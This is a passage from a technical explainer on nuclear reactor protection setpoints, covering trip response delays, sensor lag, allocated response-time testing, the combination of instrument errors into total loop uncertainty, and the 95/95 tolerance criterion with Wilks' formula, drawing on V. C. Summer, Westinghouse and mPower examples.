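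An error can also belong in both calculations. At V. C. Summer, operators work out the reactor's thermal power from measurements on the steam side of the plant, and technicians adjust the neutron detectors to match that figure every day. Suppose the figure is 2 percent too low. The reactor then runs at about 102 percent of rated power while the operators believe it is at 100 percent, so an accident would start from a higher power. The neutron detectors also read low, so the high-power trip would come late. Each effect needs its own allowance. To tell this case from double counting, an engineer has to trace what the error does to the plant, because the same 2 percent appears in the paperwork either way.

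Omitting an error is the more dangerous mistake, because the trip may then act too late. This can happen when the accident analysts and the instrument engineers each expect the other group to allow for the error. The exception in the ISA standard is therefore safe only if the accident analysts record which errors they included.

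## Response time and rate of change

In the hypothetical turbine trip, coolant pressure peaks 295 psi above the analytical limit, even though every part of the reactor trip works as designed. About a third of that rise happens before the control rods move, because the signal takes time to get from the coolant to the rods.

### Where the time goes

The delay begins in the sensing line, a narrow tube of water that connects the pressurizer to the transmitter. A pressure change travels along it at roughly the speed of sound, so this step is very short unless gas or debris gets into the tube. The transmitter then takes time to respond to the new pressure, a delay known as sensor lag. The electronics and then the trip breakers also take time to act. Finally, the magnetic field in the rod drive coils has to decay before the latches let go and the rods start to fall.

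The V. C. Summer analysts do not list these steps separately. In *Accident Analyses*, they assume a single delay for each trip, which ends when the rods are free:

| Trip | Assumed delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| High neutron flux | 0.5 |
| Low coolant flow | 1.0 |
| Loss of voltage to the coolant pumps | 1.5 |
| High or low pressurizer pressure | 2.0 |
| Very low steam generator water level | 2.0 |
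| Overtemperature and overpower | 8.5 |

The neutron flux trip is fast because its detectors respond to neutrons almost at once. The two temperature trips are slow largely because a thermometer has to heat up before its reading changes, and the 8.5 seconds include that time.

Some of the limits in *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* are shorter, such as 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow. But in technical specifications, the response time usually ends when the drive mechanisms lose power, slightly before the rods are free.

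The control rods then have to fall, and the hot fuel keeps passing stored heat to the water after the chain reaction dies down. The V. C. Summer analysts put a fuel rod's thermal time constant, which measures how slowly the rod responds to a change in power, at about 5 seconds.

### Overshoot and lag on a steady ramp

Suppose the pressure rises at a steady rate. If it passes the trip value at time zero, then after *t* seconds it has risen by the rate times *t*. When the rods come free, *t* equals the delay, so:

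overshoot = rate of rise × delay

At 50 psi per second, the pressure rises 100 psi during the 2-second delay, from the analytical limit of 2,410 psig to 2,510 psig when the rods begin to move. It rises another 195 psi, to a peak of 2,705 psig, while the rods fall and the fuel releases its heat. The delay therefore accounts for 100 of the 325 psi between the analytical limit and the safety limit.

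If the pressure rose at 5 psi per second, it would rise only 10 psi during the same 2-second delay. The overshoot depends on both the delay, which is determined mainly by the equipment, and how fast the pressure rises in a particular accident.

Sensor lag needs a second formula, because a sensor does not simply repeat the pressure a fixed time later. Engineers often approximate it as a first-order sensor, whose reading moves towards the true value at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

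rate of change of reading = (true value − reading) ÷ time constant

When a ramp begins, the reading falls behind and the gap grows. As the gap grows, the reading climbs faster, until it climbs as fast as the true pressure. The left side of the equation then equals the rate of rise, which gives:

lag error = rate of rise × time constant

For a sensor that starts with no error, the full solution is:

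lag error after *t* seconds = rate × time constant × (1 − e^(−*t* ÷ time constant))

With a time constant of 0.5 seconds and the same 50 psi per second, the reading is 16 psi low after half a second and 24 psi low after a second and a half, and it settles at 25 psi low. On a long ramp the reading passes any value half a second late, so engineers can add the time constant to the other delays.

If the pressure instead jumped from 2,235 to 2,400 psig and stayed there, the same sensor would take 1.2 seconds to read 2,385 psig. That is more than twice its time constant, because its reading rises more slowly as it approaches the final value. A response time therefore means little unless the engineer also states what kind of change the sensor was measuring.

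### Counting the delay once

In the accident analysis for V. C. Summer, analysts assume that the high-pressure trip acts 2 seconds after pressure reaches 2,450 psig. Because the analysis already includes this delay, the difference between 2,450 psig and the plant's normal setpoint covers only instrument and setpoint errors.

The delay is better included in the accident analysis than in the setpoint calculation, because an accident model calculates the rate of pressure rise for each event. If the analysts instead assumed that the rods came free the instant the pressure reached some value, an instrument engineer could convert the 2 seconds into 100 psi and set the trip that much lower. But the engineer would need a single rate of rise for all the events that rely on the trip, and would have to choose the fastest.

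If both groups allow for the delay, the nominal setpoint in the worked example drops from 2,385 to 2,285 psig. The reactor would then trip before the spray valves had fully opened, and minor disturbances would shut the plant down.

Suppose instead that neither group allows for the delay. The model would predict a peak of 2,605 psig, leaving an apparent margin of 130 psi below the safety limit. The owner might use 100 psi of that margin to raise the analytical limit to 2,510 psig, and raise the setpoint to match. The predicted peak would then be 2,705 psig, but the real peak would be about 2,805 psig, 70 psi above the safety limit.

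A routine setpoint test would not reveal the mistake, because the technician varies the test signal slowly. Both the overshoot and the lag error shrink to nothing as the signal's rate of change approaches zero.

### Trips that act on rate or on an early sign

A protection system can make up for some of its delay by reacting to how fast a quantity is changing. The V. C. Summer nuclear plant trips its reactor when two of four detector channels show neutron flux rising faster than a set rate.

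A circuit can provide such a trip by subtracting a lagged copy of the power signal from the original. By the lag formula, the difference on a steady ramp approaches the rate times the copy's time constant, so it measures the rate. Suppose the time constant is 2 seconds and the trip acts when the difference reaches 5 percent of full power. If power rises from 50 percent at 4 percent per second, the trip acts after about 2 seconds, at 58 percent. A trip fixed at 118 percent, the value in the V. C. Summer analysis, would act only after 17 seconds.

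If power rose at 2 percent per second, however, the difference would never exceed 4 percent, and the rate trip would not act no matter how high the power went. A plant therefore still needs the fixed trip. V. C. Summer keeps both trips active at all times, but its table of assumed trip values and delays omits the rate trip, which suggests that the analysts treat it as a backup.

The trips in the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for another pressurized water reactor design, include a high rate of change in neutron flux and a low doubling time, which is the time in which power doubles. Doubling time suits a reactor that is starting up, when power can grow exponentially from a very low level. The overshoot is then a multiple instead of a fixed amount:

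power when the rods come free = power at the trip × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

During a 0.5-second delay, reactor power rises by about 3.5 percent if it doubles every 10 seconds, and by 100 percent if it doubles every 0.5 seconds. An AI trigger would have the same problem if capability grew exponentially between tests.

In the V. C. Summer analysis of the fastest power surges, the fuel itself limits the power during the delay. As the fuel heats up, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which stops the rise before the control rods arrive.

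Other trips gain time by sensing the cause of a problem. When the coolant pumps lose their electrical supply, they slow down gradually, so a trip on low voltage can act before the flow has fallen far. Its assumed delay is half a second longer than that of the low-flow trip, but the delay begins earlier. The V. C. Summer analysis does not assume a specific voltage setting, presumably because a complete loss of supply would drop the voltage below any reasonable setting.

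The overtemperature trip has to cope with slow thermometers and with the time the water takes to flow from the core to them. Its electronics use **lead-lag compensation**, which adds to the signal a term proportional to its rate of change. If a thermometer reads low because the temperature is rising, the extra term raises the signal towards the true value. The strength of this term is the lead time. A second setting, the lag time, smooths the result. On a steady ramp, the remaining error is:

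error = rate of rise × (sensor time constant + lag time − lead time)

If a thermometer has a time constant of 4 seconds and its signal is compensated with a lead time of 4 seconds and a lag time of 0.5 seconds, the compensated channel behaves like a sensor with a time constant of 0.5 seconds.

The drawback is that the circuit also amplifies noise. It multiplies very fast changes in the signal by the lead time divided by the lag time, whether they come from the temperature itself or from electrical noise that enters the wiring after the thermometer. Here the factor is 8, so noise equivalent to 0.2 °F becomes 1.6 °F and may cause a needless trip. A longer lag time would reduce the noise but bring back some of the delay. The owner could also move the setpoint further from normal operation, but the trip would then act later in a real accident.

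### Tests and allocated values

The standard specifications for Westinghouse plants long required owners to test each channel's response time periodically. Testing a whole channel at once is difficult, so technicians usually test it in overlapping steps. They test the sensor in its own step because that test requires special equipment and often an outside contractor.

In a hydraulic test, the technician applies a rising pressure to the transmitter and to a much faster reference sensor, then measures how much the transmitter lags. Noise analysis estimates response time from the small natural fluctuations in the transmitter's output while the plant runs, since a slow transmitter smooths out the fastest ones. For some transmitter designs, the technician can switch the power off and on and time the output's recovery.

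In the 1990s, owners of Westinghouse plants proposed to stop the periodic tests of pressure sensors. They would use a fixed, or "allocated", value for the sensor and test only the rest of the channel:

channel response time = allocated sensor time + measured time of the rest

If the sensor's allocated time were 0.5 seconds and the rest of the channel took 0.7 seconds, the total would be 1.2 seconds, within the 2 seconds the safety analysis allows. The allocated value could come from past tests, new measurements or the vendor's specifications.

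The owners relied heavily on *Investigation of Response Time Testing Requirements*, a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. EPRI reviewed about 4,200 test results from 39 plants and found no pressure sensor that had failed its response time requirement. It also examined the sensors' main components for faults that could slow a sensor without changing its output. Nearly all the faults that slowed a sensor also made its readings inaccurate, so calibration, which technicians do more often, would reveal them.

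The agency accepted this argument in the NRC's *Review of Westinghouse Electric Corporation Topical Report WCAP-13632, Revision 2* (1995), but it imposed conditions to deal with three exceptions:

- Transmitters made by Rosemount contain oil that carries the pressure to the sensing element, and a slow leak can make them sluggish while calibration still looks normal. Owners must monitor these transmitters for drift, or calibrate them with a fast-changing pressure while watching both input and output.
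- Some transmitters have adjustable damping, which a technician can set wrongly during calibration without affecting the steady output. Owners must secure the adjustment or run a hydraulic test after every calibration.
- Rough handling or a manufacturing fault can crimp the thin capillary tubes on some sensors. Owners must test the response time of these sensors after installing them and after any work that might damage the tubes.

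Owners must also test every new or refurbished transmitter before use. Manufacturers normally give only generic response times, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), and a transmitter's response may change between the factory and the plant.

The 4,200 tests found no failures, which is a strong record. If the tests were independent, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 1,400 tests with 95 percent confidence. But the tests covered many sensor models, so they are weaker evidence about any one model. EPRI also had to revise its study after the owners' work exposed technical inaccuracies about two makes of transmitter. Because an allocated value is a constant, the calculated total response time stays the same if a sensor slows down unnoticed.

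The owners also offered a check that the NRC noted was not part of the justification. They multiplied the allowances for the sensor, signal conditioning and logic by five, combined them as a root mean square, and found that every trip still met its limit. This is weak evidence, because delays in a chain add up and their root mean square is always smaller than their sum. The better argument is that most faults that slow a pressure sensor also spoil its calibration.

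That argument does not extend to the thermometers. A thermometer that fits loosely in its metal well warms up slowly but still settles at the right temperature, so an ordinary calibration would miss the fault. The preface to ISA's *Performance Monitoring for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrument Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* (2002) confirms that owners must still test these thermometers periodically. Technicians pass a step of electric current through the thermometer and record how it heats up. They repeat the test at normal operating conditions because the flow of water past the thermometer can greatly affect its response time.

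Owners have also sought to drop response time tests further along the channel. In its *Response to a Request for Additional Information* (2000), Northeast Nuclear Energy Company sought to end periodic response time tests of both pressure sensors and protection channels at Millstone 3 in Connecticut. By 2002, the industry had cut back such tests for some electronic modules, logic circuits and relays, according to the ISA committee. Westinghouse (2023) analysed eliminating both response time tests and channel checks, in which operators compare the readings of redundant channels. The NRC relied partly on channel checks to catch faulty sensors in its 1995 decision, so a plant that dropped both the tests and the checks would need another way to detect those faults.

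## Total loop uncertainty and the trip setpoint

Because the accident analysis covers the delay, the 25 psi between the analytical limit and the nominal setpoint in the worked example only has to cover the instrument channel's errors. To check whether 25 psi is enough, engineers list the channel's sources of error, estimate the size of each, and combine them into the total loop uncertainty. They subtract this total from the analytical limit to get the limiting trip setpoint, or add it if the trip is on a falling variable such as low coolant pressure.

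### The sources of error

Arnholt (2012), in *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, provides a checklist of errors that engineers must consider for each channel of the mPower, a small reactor that Babcock & Wilcox was designing. Few channels have all of them. The main ones are:

| Error source | Cause | How engineers know its size |
|---|---|---|
| Process measurement effects | The fluid differs from its assumed state, for example in density | Calculation from plant conditions |
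| Sensor accuracy | The transmitter's response is not perfectly straight or repeatable | Manufacturer's data sheet |
| Sensor drift | The output changes between calibrations | Calibration records or the manufacturer's figure |
| Sensor temperature effect | The room is warmer or cooler than during calibration | Manufacturer's coefficient and the expected temperature change |
| Static pressure effect | High pressure on both sides shifts a transmitter that measures a pressure difference | Manufacturer's data; technicians can often calibrate it out |
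| Radiation, accident heat and earthquakes | Abnormal conditions disturb the transmitter | Qualification tests |
| Test equipment | The gauge and meter have errors of their own | Data sheets for the gauge and meter |
| Electronics | Modules in the cabinet have their own accuracy, drift and temperature effect | Manufacturer's data and calibration records |
| Digital quantization | A converter turns a smooth signal into steps | Number of steps in the converter |

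The manufacturer's accuracy figure includes hysteresis, the difference between readings at the same pressure when it is rising and when it is falling. Technicians often calibrate with a single pass up and down, which cannot show how well the readings repeat, so Reagan and colleagues include the manufacturer's figure as a separate term. *Westinghouse Generic Setpoint Methodology* (Tuley, 2012) lets a plant set this term to zero if its technicians verify every part of the figure during calibration.

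Manufacturers usually state the temperature effect as a percentage of span for a given change in temperature. If a transmitter shifts by up to 1 percent of span per 100 °F, and the room may be 50 °F warmer or cooler than it was during calibration, the allowance is 0.5 percent of span.

Digital rounding error is usually tiny. A 12-bit converter divides a span of 800 psi into 4,096 steps of about 0.2 psi, so the error is at most about 0.1 psi, or 0.012 percent of span. When a plant swaps analog electronics for digital cards that do the same job, Tuley replaces the old allowances for accuracy, temperature and drift with figures for the new cards.

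The same kind of transmitter can need different allowances for different jobs. At Beaver Valley 2, the high-pressure trip has an analytical limit of 2,405 psig and a setpoint of 2,375 psig, a gap of 30 psi or 3.8 percent of span. The low-pressure signal, which starts emergency cooling because a pipe may have broken, has a gap of 111 psi, or 13.9 percent of span. A broken pipe can expose the transmitter to heat and radiation and let current leak through hot cable insulation, so Reagan and colleagues include those effects for the low-pressure signal but not for the high-pressure trip. Westinghouse keeps most of the error values proprietary, so the public report does not show how much of the 111 psi is spare.

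### Why independent errors combine as squares

Suppose that two errors, *x* and *y*, each average zero. The square of their sum is:

(*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*

Over many readings, the average of *x*² is the variance of *x*, which is the square of its standard deviation, and the same holds for *y*. If the errors are independent, a positive *x* comes with a negative *y* as often as with a positive one, and the term 2*xy* averages to zero. That leaves:

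variance of (*x* + *y*) = variance of *x* + variance of *y*

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this sum. The same argument works for any number of errors, and it gives the **square-root-sum-of-squares** rule:

combined error = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + …)

Independent errors of 3 psi and 4 psi therefore combine to 5 psi rather than 7. Engineers usually state each error as two standard deviations, and they can put these figures directly into the formula because doubling every term doubles the result. The 95/95 criterion sets how sure they must be of each figure.

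The rule holds only if the errors are independent, or at least uncorrelated, because otherwise the term 2*xy* does not average to zero. Each error must also average zero. If *x* averages 3 psi, the total is off by 3 psi on average, however small the scatter.

The variances of independent errors add whatever the shape of their distributions, but two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of the errors only if the total roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. If an error does not follow one, engineers can use a bounding normal distribution, which is wide enough to cover the real spread in the region that matters. A rounding error, for example, is equally likely to fall anywhere between its limits. Its standard deviation is 58 percent of the limit, so an engineer who enters the limit as two standard deviations underestimates it at 50 percent. The difference is harmless for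 an error of 0.1 psi, but it could matter for a large one.

The sum of many independent errors of similar size roughly follows a bell curve, even if the individual errors do not. This approximation is less reliable when one error is much larger than the rest, because the total then has nearly the same shape as that error.

Squaring also makes small terms almost irrelevant. If one error is a tenth the size of another, including it raises the combined figure by only 0.5 percent. Arnholt therefore lets engineers neglect a random, independent term that is less than a tenth of another one in the same device. Westinghouse similarly lets them neglect the errors of test equipment that is ten times as accurate as the device under test. The equipment at Beaver Valley 2 typically did not meet that standard, so Reagan and colleagues had to include its errors.

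### The worked example in numbers

The high-pressure channel in the worked example has six random errors and one bias. Sensor drift is 1.0 percent of span. Sensor accuracy, the sensor temperature effect, test equipment, rack accuracy and rack drift are 0.5 percent each ("rack" means the electronics in the cabinet). The bias is also 0.5 percent, in the direction that makes the channel read low. If the six random errors are independent:

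random part = √(1.0² + 5 × 0.5²) = √2.25 = 1.5 percent of span

total loop uncertainty = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 percent of span = 16 psi

limiting trip setpoint = 2,410 − 16 = 2,394 psig

The nominal setpoint of 2,385 psig is 9 psi on the safe side of this limit, so it is acceptable.

If the engineers simply added all seven figures, the allowance would be 4.0 percent of span, or 32 psi. The limiting trip setpoint would drop to 2,378 psig, and the owner would have to lower the nominal setpoint by at least 7 psi.

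Straight addition guards against all six random errors exceeding their stated sizes at once in the direction that delays the trip. Each error has about a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding its stated size in that direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six do so together is about 1 in 4 billion.

With the setpoint at 2,385 psig, the bias takes up 4 of the 25 psi and leaves 21 psi for the random errors. Their combined standard deviation is 6 psi, so a late trip would require an error of 3.5 standard deviations. If the errors followed a perfect bell curve, the chance of that would be about 1 in 4,300. That figure is not very trustworthy, because few engineers have enough data to know the shape of the curve so far from its centre.

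The calculation is for one channel. Tuley also bases each protection calculation on a single channel, and so takes no credit for the other channels that measure the same pressure.

### Why biases go outside the root

A bias of 0.5 percent adds 4 psi to the allowance. Removing one of the 0.5 percent random errors would lower the allowance by only about 0.7 psi. If an engineer treated the bias as a random error and included it under the square root, the allowance would be 12.6 psi instead of 16, and the limiting trip setpoint would be more than 3 psi too high.

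The sign of a bias also matters. Engineers must allow for a low reading in a trip on rising pressure and a high reading in a trip on falling pressure, because each delays the trip. If engineers know a bias's size but not its direction, Arnholt has them add it in the worst direction. If they know both, technicians may be able to remove the bias during calibration, and engineers can then leave it out of the calculation. Arnholt also has engineers add a random error in the worst direction if its distribution is too far from normal to be combined with the other errors under the square root.

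An earlier revision of the mPower report, *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011), also let engineers offset two known biases of opposite sign against each other. The 2012 revision no longer lists this among its assumptions. Offsetting is sound if both biases are always present. But suppose one makes the channel read 0.5 percent low all the time and the other makes it read 0.5 percent high only when the room is hot. In a cool room, the first bias remains, with no allowance to cover it.

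It can be hard to tell a bias from a random error. Manufacturers commonly state the effects of accident heat, radiation and earthquakes with a plus-or-minus sign, which many engineers take to mean the error is random. Tuley argues that treating these effects as biases is often more appropriate at a particular plant. The sign may only mean that some transmitters read high after exposure and others read low, while any one transmitter always shifts the same way. Westinghouse therefore adds these effects outside the square root.

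### What happens when errors are correlated

If two errors tend to rise and fall together, the term 2*xy* no longer averages to zero. Its size depends on the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step:

combined error = √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)

When *r* is 1, the expression under the root equals (*a* + *b*)², so the combined error is the plain sum. In the worked example, suppose that sensor drift and test equipment error turn out to be correlated:

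| Correlation | Random part (% of span) | Total loop uncertainty (psi) | Limiting trip setpoint (psig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 16.0 | 2,394.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 17.3 | 2,392.7 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 18.4 | 2,391.6 |

Even a perfect correlation between these two errors would add only 2.4 psi to the total, and the nominal setpoint would remain acceptable. A moderate correlation among all six random errors would add much more. If every pair had a correlation of 0.46, the total would reach 25 psi and use up the whole gap. A shared cause, such as heat affecting both the sensor and the electronics, might produce such a pattern.

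Engineers seldom know the correlation well enough to put it into the formula, so they usually add dependent errors as if they were perfectly correlated, then treat the sum as a single random error under the square root. This is cautious, and it only requires them to decide which errors depend on each other.

Reagan and colleagues group the test equipment error with both drift and calibration error, because a later drift test uses the same procedure and usually the same equipment. But the pressure gauge and the voltmeter work on different physical principles, and Westinghouse combines their errors with each other as squares.

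The temperature effect stays separate, because technicians calibrate the transmitter and later check its drift at nearly the same temperature.

The random part of Westinghouse's formula for a sensor is therefore:

√[(test equipment + drift)² + (test equipment + calibration)² + accuracy² + temperature² + pressure²]

The test equipment error appears twice because it enters both measurements. If the 0.5 percent for sensor accuracy in the worked example stands for the calibration error, this grouping gives:

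random part = √[(0.5 + 1.0)² + (0.5 + 0.5)² + 3 × 0.5²] = √4.0 = 2.0 percent of span

With the bias, the total is 2.5 percent, or 20 psi, and the limiting trip setpoint is 2,390 psig. The nominal setpoint still meets this limit, but its margin shrinks from 9 to 5 psi.

### How Westinghouse came to its method

In March 1977, the NRC sent several owners of Westinghouse plants questions about how they determined instrument setpoints. Westinghouse described the statistical method as the answer to those questions in its 1984 report for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, part of the series that Reagan and colleagues later continued. Tuley dates the first calculations to June 1978 and names the report for D. C. Cook 2, a plant in Michigan, as the first of its kind.

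Westinghouse listed more margin as a direct benefit of the method. If the safety analysis and the setpoint stay the same, a smaller error allowance leaves more room between them. Owners and their vendor thus had an interest in finding that errors were independent, so each such claim deserves close scrutiny. The 1984 report cited the NRC's approval of another Westinghouse procedure to show that statistical methods were acceptable. But that procedure covered uncertainties in reactor core design, so its approval is weak evidence that the errors in a pressure channel are independent. The physics of the equipment and the way technicians test it provide a stronger argument for independence.

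Westinghouse did not treat every error as independent. In an example for Comanche Peak, it added two of the four sensor errors together before squaring, which gave 1.66 percent of span instead of the 1.32 percent it would have found if all four were independent. In a later example for a water level channel at Millstone 3, Reagan and colleagues (1995) found a sensor error of 2.0 percent with dependence and 1.5 percent without it. For the electronics, the figures were 1.5 and 1.3 percent.

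The grouping has changed over time. Reagan and colleagues describe their equations for Beaver Valley 2 as significantly different from earlier ones, partly because the new equations treat calibration error and drift as independent of each other. They justify this by citing the owner's commitment to track calibration results over time and check that the assumption still holds. Without that commitment, they would have had to use a larger allowance, which would have made the limit more restrictive.

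### The mPower sample calculation

Arnholt works through a high-pressure channel with a span of 1,100 psi and an analytical limit of 1,047.0 psig. He assumes that there are no biases and that all seven errors are independent. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives each error's share of the sum of squares:

| Error | Percent of span | psi | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor environment | 2.50 | 27.50 | 77% |
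| Sensor drift | 1.25 | 13.75 | 19% |
| Tolerance for the setting after calibration | 0.50 | 5.50 | 3% |
| Sensor accuracy | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1% |
| Digital protection system | 0.10 | 1.10 | under 1% |
| Test equipment | 0.06 | 0.69 | under 1% |
| Power supply | 0.05 | 0.55 | under 1% |

The square root of the sum of squares of the seven errors is 2.85 percent of span, or 31.4 psi, which gives a limiting trip setpoint of 1,015.6 psig. Two of the errors account for almost all of the 31.4 psi. If Arnholt had left out the other five, the setpoint would have moved by only about 0.6 psi.

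The largest figure, which is also the least exact, covers the effects of temperature, humidity, radiation and vibration on a sensor in a mild environment. Arnholt deliberately set it high and reports that the manufacturer's data confirm it is conservative. It makes up 77 percent of the sum of squares, so the accuracy of the total depends mostly on this choice.

Arnholt then subtracts another 55 psi, or 5 percent of span, as a margin based on engineering judgment:

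nominal trip setpoint = 1,047.0 − 31.4 − 55.0 = 960.6 psig

This margin is larger than the whole calculated uncertainty, and the choice between root-sum-square and straight addition hardly matters here. Even straight addition would give an allowance of about 52 psi, which is less than the 86.4 psi between the nominal setpoint and the analytical limit. In the worked example, where the gap is only 25 psi, whether the setpoint is acceptable depends on the method.

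Arnholt and Westinghouse apply the same general rule to dependent errors but disagree about which errors are dependent. Arnholt considers most errors in a channel independent, and his sample calculation enters the test equipment error as a separate term. Grouping it with other errors, as Westinghouse does, would raise the allowance only from 31.4 to about 31.8 psi, because Arnholt assumes very accurate test equipment.

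Arnholt and Westinghouse differ more over accident conditions. Arnholt's general formula puts the effects of accident heat and radiation under the square root, while Westinghouse adds them outside it. If the 2.5 percent in the sample were an accident effect, Westinghouse's treatment would raise the allowance from 31.4 to 42.6 psi and lower the limiting trip setpoint to 1,004.4 psig. Classifying an error as random or as a bias can change the allowance more than several of the smaller errors combined.

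### Limiting or nominal setpoint

Arnholt treats the limiting trip setpoint as the boundary that protects the analytical limit. Tuley does not rely on that setpoint and instead subtracts the total loop uncertainty from the gap between the analytical limit and the nominal setpoint, calling the result the margin. In the worked example, the margin is 25 − 16 = 9 psi, which is also the distance between the limiting and nominal setpoints, so both approaches accept the channel.

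They differ when technicians test it. Suppose the technicians find the trip set at 2,393 psig. This is still on the safe side of the limiting trip setpoint, but the setting has moved 8 psi from its nominal value, twice the 4 psi that the calculation allows for drift in the electronics. Tuley objects that testing against the limiting setpoint would give a false sense of security here, especially at plants with large historical margins. The calculation assumes that the equipment works as designed, and drift of twice the expected amount is evidence that it does not. Westinghouse therefore tests the electronics against a narrow band around the nominal setpoint.

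## The 95/95 criterion

The error figures in a setpoint calculation usually come from tests on a limited number of instruments. If a manufacturer tests ten transmitters, those ten may be more accurate than the rest of their kind. The 95/95 criterion guards against this by requiring 95 percent confidence that the stated error range covers at least 95 percent of all errors of that kind, including those of untested instruments.

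Editions of the ISA standard before 2018 explained how to combine random and bias errors but, as the NRC noted in 2021, gave no criteria for how large each random estimate should be. The 2018 edition requires every random, independent error term to meet the 95/95 criterion.

### Three intervals from the same ten readings

Suppose that ten transmitters of one model measure a true pressure of 2,385 psig with these errors in psi, invented for teaching:

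−2.3, −1.7, −1.2, −0.7, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5

A negative error means that the transmitter reads low, which delays the trip. The average error is −0.3 psi and the sample standard deviation is 1.2 psi. From these two numbers, an engineer can calculate three intervals that people often confuse:

| Interval | What it covers | Calculation | Result (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the mean | The model's true average error, with 95 percent confidence | −0.3 ± 2.26 × 1.2 ÷ √10 | −1.16 to 0.56 |
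| Interval for a known population | 95 percent of all errors, if the true average and standard deviation are exactly −0.3 and 1.2 | −0.3 ± 1.96 × 1.2 | −2.65 to 2.05 |
| Tolerance interval | At least 95 percent of all errors, with 95 percent confidence, given only ten readings | −0.3 ± 3.38 × 1.2 | −4.36 to 3.76 |

The confidence interval for the mean is no use as an allowance for a single transmitter. Six of the ten readings already fall outside it, and it would keep shrinking if the manufacturer tested more units, even though individual transmitters would vary as much as before. The interval for a known population answers the right question but assumes knowledge that ten readings cannot provide. Only the tolerance interval meets the 95/95 criterion. Its general formula is:

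tolerance interval = sample mean ± *k* × sample standard deviation

The factor *k* depends on the number of readings. For errors that follow a bell curve, the two-sided 95/95 factors are:

| Readings | *k* | Half-width if the standard deviation is 1.2 psi |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 4.06 psi |
| 20 | 2.75 | 3.30 psi |
| 30 | 2.55 | 3.06 psi |
| 100 | 2.23 | 2.68 psi |
| Known population | 1.96 | 2.35 psi |

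The factor is large for small samples mainly because a small sample can badly understate the spread. About one in 20 samples of ten readings has a standard deviation less than 61 percent of the true one. Dividing 1.96 by 0.61 gives about 3.2, and allowing for error in the sample mean raises the factor another 5 percent, to 3.38. If an engineer used 1.96 with ten readings, the interval would cover 95 percent of errors only a little more than a third of the time.

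The confidence interval for the mean of the ten readings includes zero, so the engineer might treat the transmitters as unbiased and enter a symmetric error in the calculation. The NRC accepted in its 2014 draft that this can be appropriate but warned that it generally calls for a larger standard deviation. Here the simplest way to allow for this is to widen the error to ±4.36 psi, so that it still covers the low end of the tolerance interval. That is 0.54 percent of span, slightly more than the 0.5 percent that the worked example allows for sensor accuracy.

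No factor can correct for a sample that is not random. If all ten transmitters came from one production batch, they may share a flaw or a strength that other batches lack. Manufacturers often publish an error figure without stating whether it meets the 95/95 criterion. The NRC suggested that these manufacturers might at least disclose how many units they tested and how they derived the figure, so that an engineer could calculate a proper range.

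### Wilks' formula and the 59 runs

Accident analysts have the same problem with computer runs instead of transmitters. They want a bound on peak pressure that holds for at least 95 percent of all possible runs, but the results may not follow a bell curve, so the factors above may not apply. Samuel Wilks's 1941 method works for any continuous distribution.

Consider the pressure that exactly 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but each randomly drawn run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. The chance that all *N* runs fall below it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *N* times. If that happens, even the highest result is too low to serve as a bound. In every other case at least one run has reached the unknown pressure, so the highest result covers at least 95 percent of all possible runs. Therefore:

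confidence = 1 − 0.95^*N*

With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9 percent, and with 59 it is 95.15 percent, so the analysts can run the model 59 times and use the highest peak pressure as a one-sided 95/95 bound.

Morreale also gives the formula for a two-sided interval, from the lowest result to the highest:

confidence = 1 − 0.95^*N* − *N* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*N* − 1)

This requires 93 runs. A further extension covers several outputs at once. One-sided bounds on coolant pressure, the DNB ratio and fuel temperature that all hold simultaneously require 124 runs.

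In Morreale's example, a full statistical treatment takes 2 million runs, with 2,000 accident runs for each of 1,000 starting states of the plant. Wilks' method reduces this to 3,481 runs, with 59 for each of 59 states, although Morreale recommends keeping the full set of runs for each state in most cases. He describes the resulting 95/95 trip time as the time by which the reactor trips with 95 percent probability in 95 percent of its possible states. This differs from a tolerance interval because neither percentage is a confidence level that accounts for the limited number of runs.

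Wilks' method is less attractive for instruments, because testing 59 transmitters costs far more than 59 computer runs. With ten transmitters, the formula gives only 40 percent confidence that the largest error, 2.3 psi in the data above, covers 95 percent of errors. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve lets an engineer reach 95 percent confidence with so few readings, by setting the bound well beyond the largest error in the sample.

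### Why a 95 percent allowance leaves a 2.5 percent chance

The limiting trip setpoint in the worked example, 2,394 psig, is 16 psi below the analytical limit. Bias accounts for 4 psi of this margin, which leaves 12 psi for random error. If that 12 psi meets the 95/95 criterion, at least 95 percent of the random errors lie between −12 and +12 psi.

At most 5 percent of errors are larger, and if the errors are symmetric, half of those make the channel trip early. A channel set exactly at the limiting trip setpoint therefore has at most a 2.5 percent chance of tripping past the analytical limit because of random error. At the nominal setpoint of 2,385 psig, the chance is much smaller. These estimates don't include broken equipment or software faults.

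The NRC's 2014 draft claimed that the 2.5 percent figure did not depend on the shape of the error distribution. One of the industry comments that Hutchins submitted for NEI pointed out that the figure requires a symmetric distribution. If all the large errors were in the late direction, it would be 5 percent. NRC staff accepted this in their draft replies to comments, written in about 2015. The agency later released the replies in the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, with a notice that it had never approved them and that they have no regulatory significance.

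### The dispute over 2.5 and 5 percent

Hutchins objected mainly that the draft allowed only a 2.5 percent chance of passing the analytical limit, when the established practice was to accept 5 percent. He cited NEDC-31336P-A, a General Electric setpoint method that the NRC had approved.

The General Electric method is one-sided. It looks for the error that only 5 percent of cases exceed in the late direction and ignores how many are early. On a bell curve, that point is 1.645 standard deviations from the average. The two-sided limit is 1.96, which engineers commonly round to 2. In the worked example:

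one-sided random allowance = 12 × 1.645 ÷ 2 = 9.9 psi

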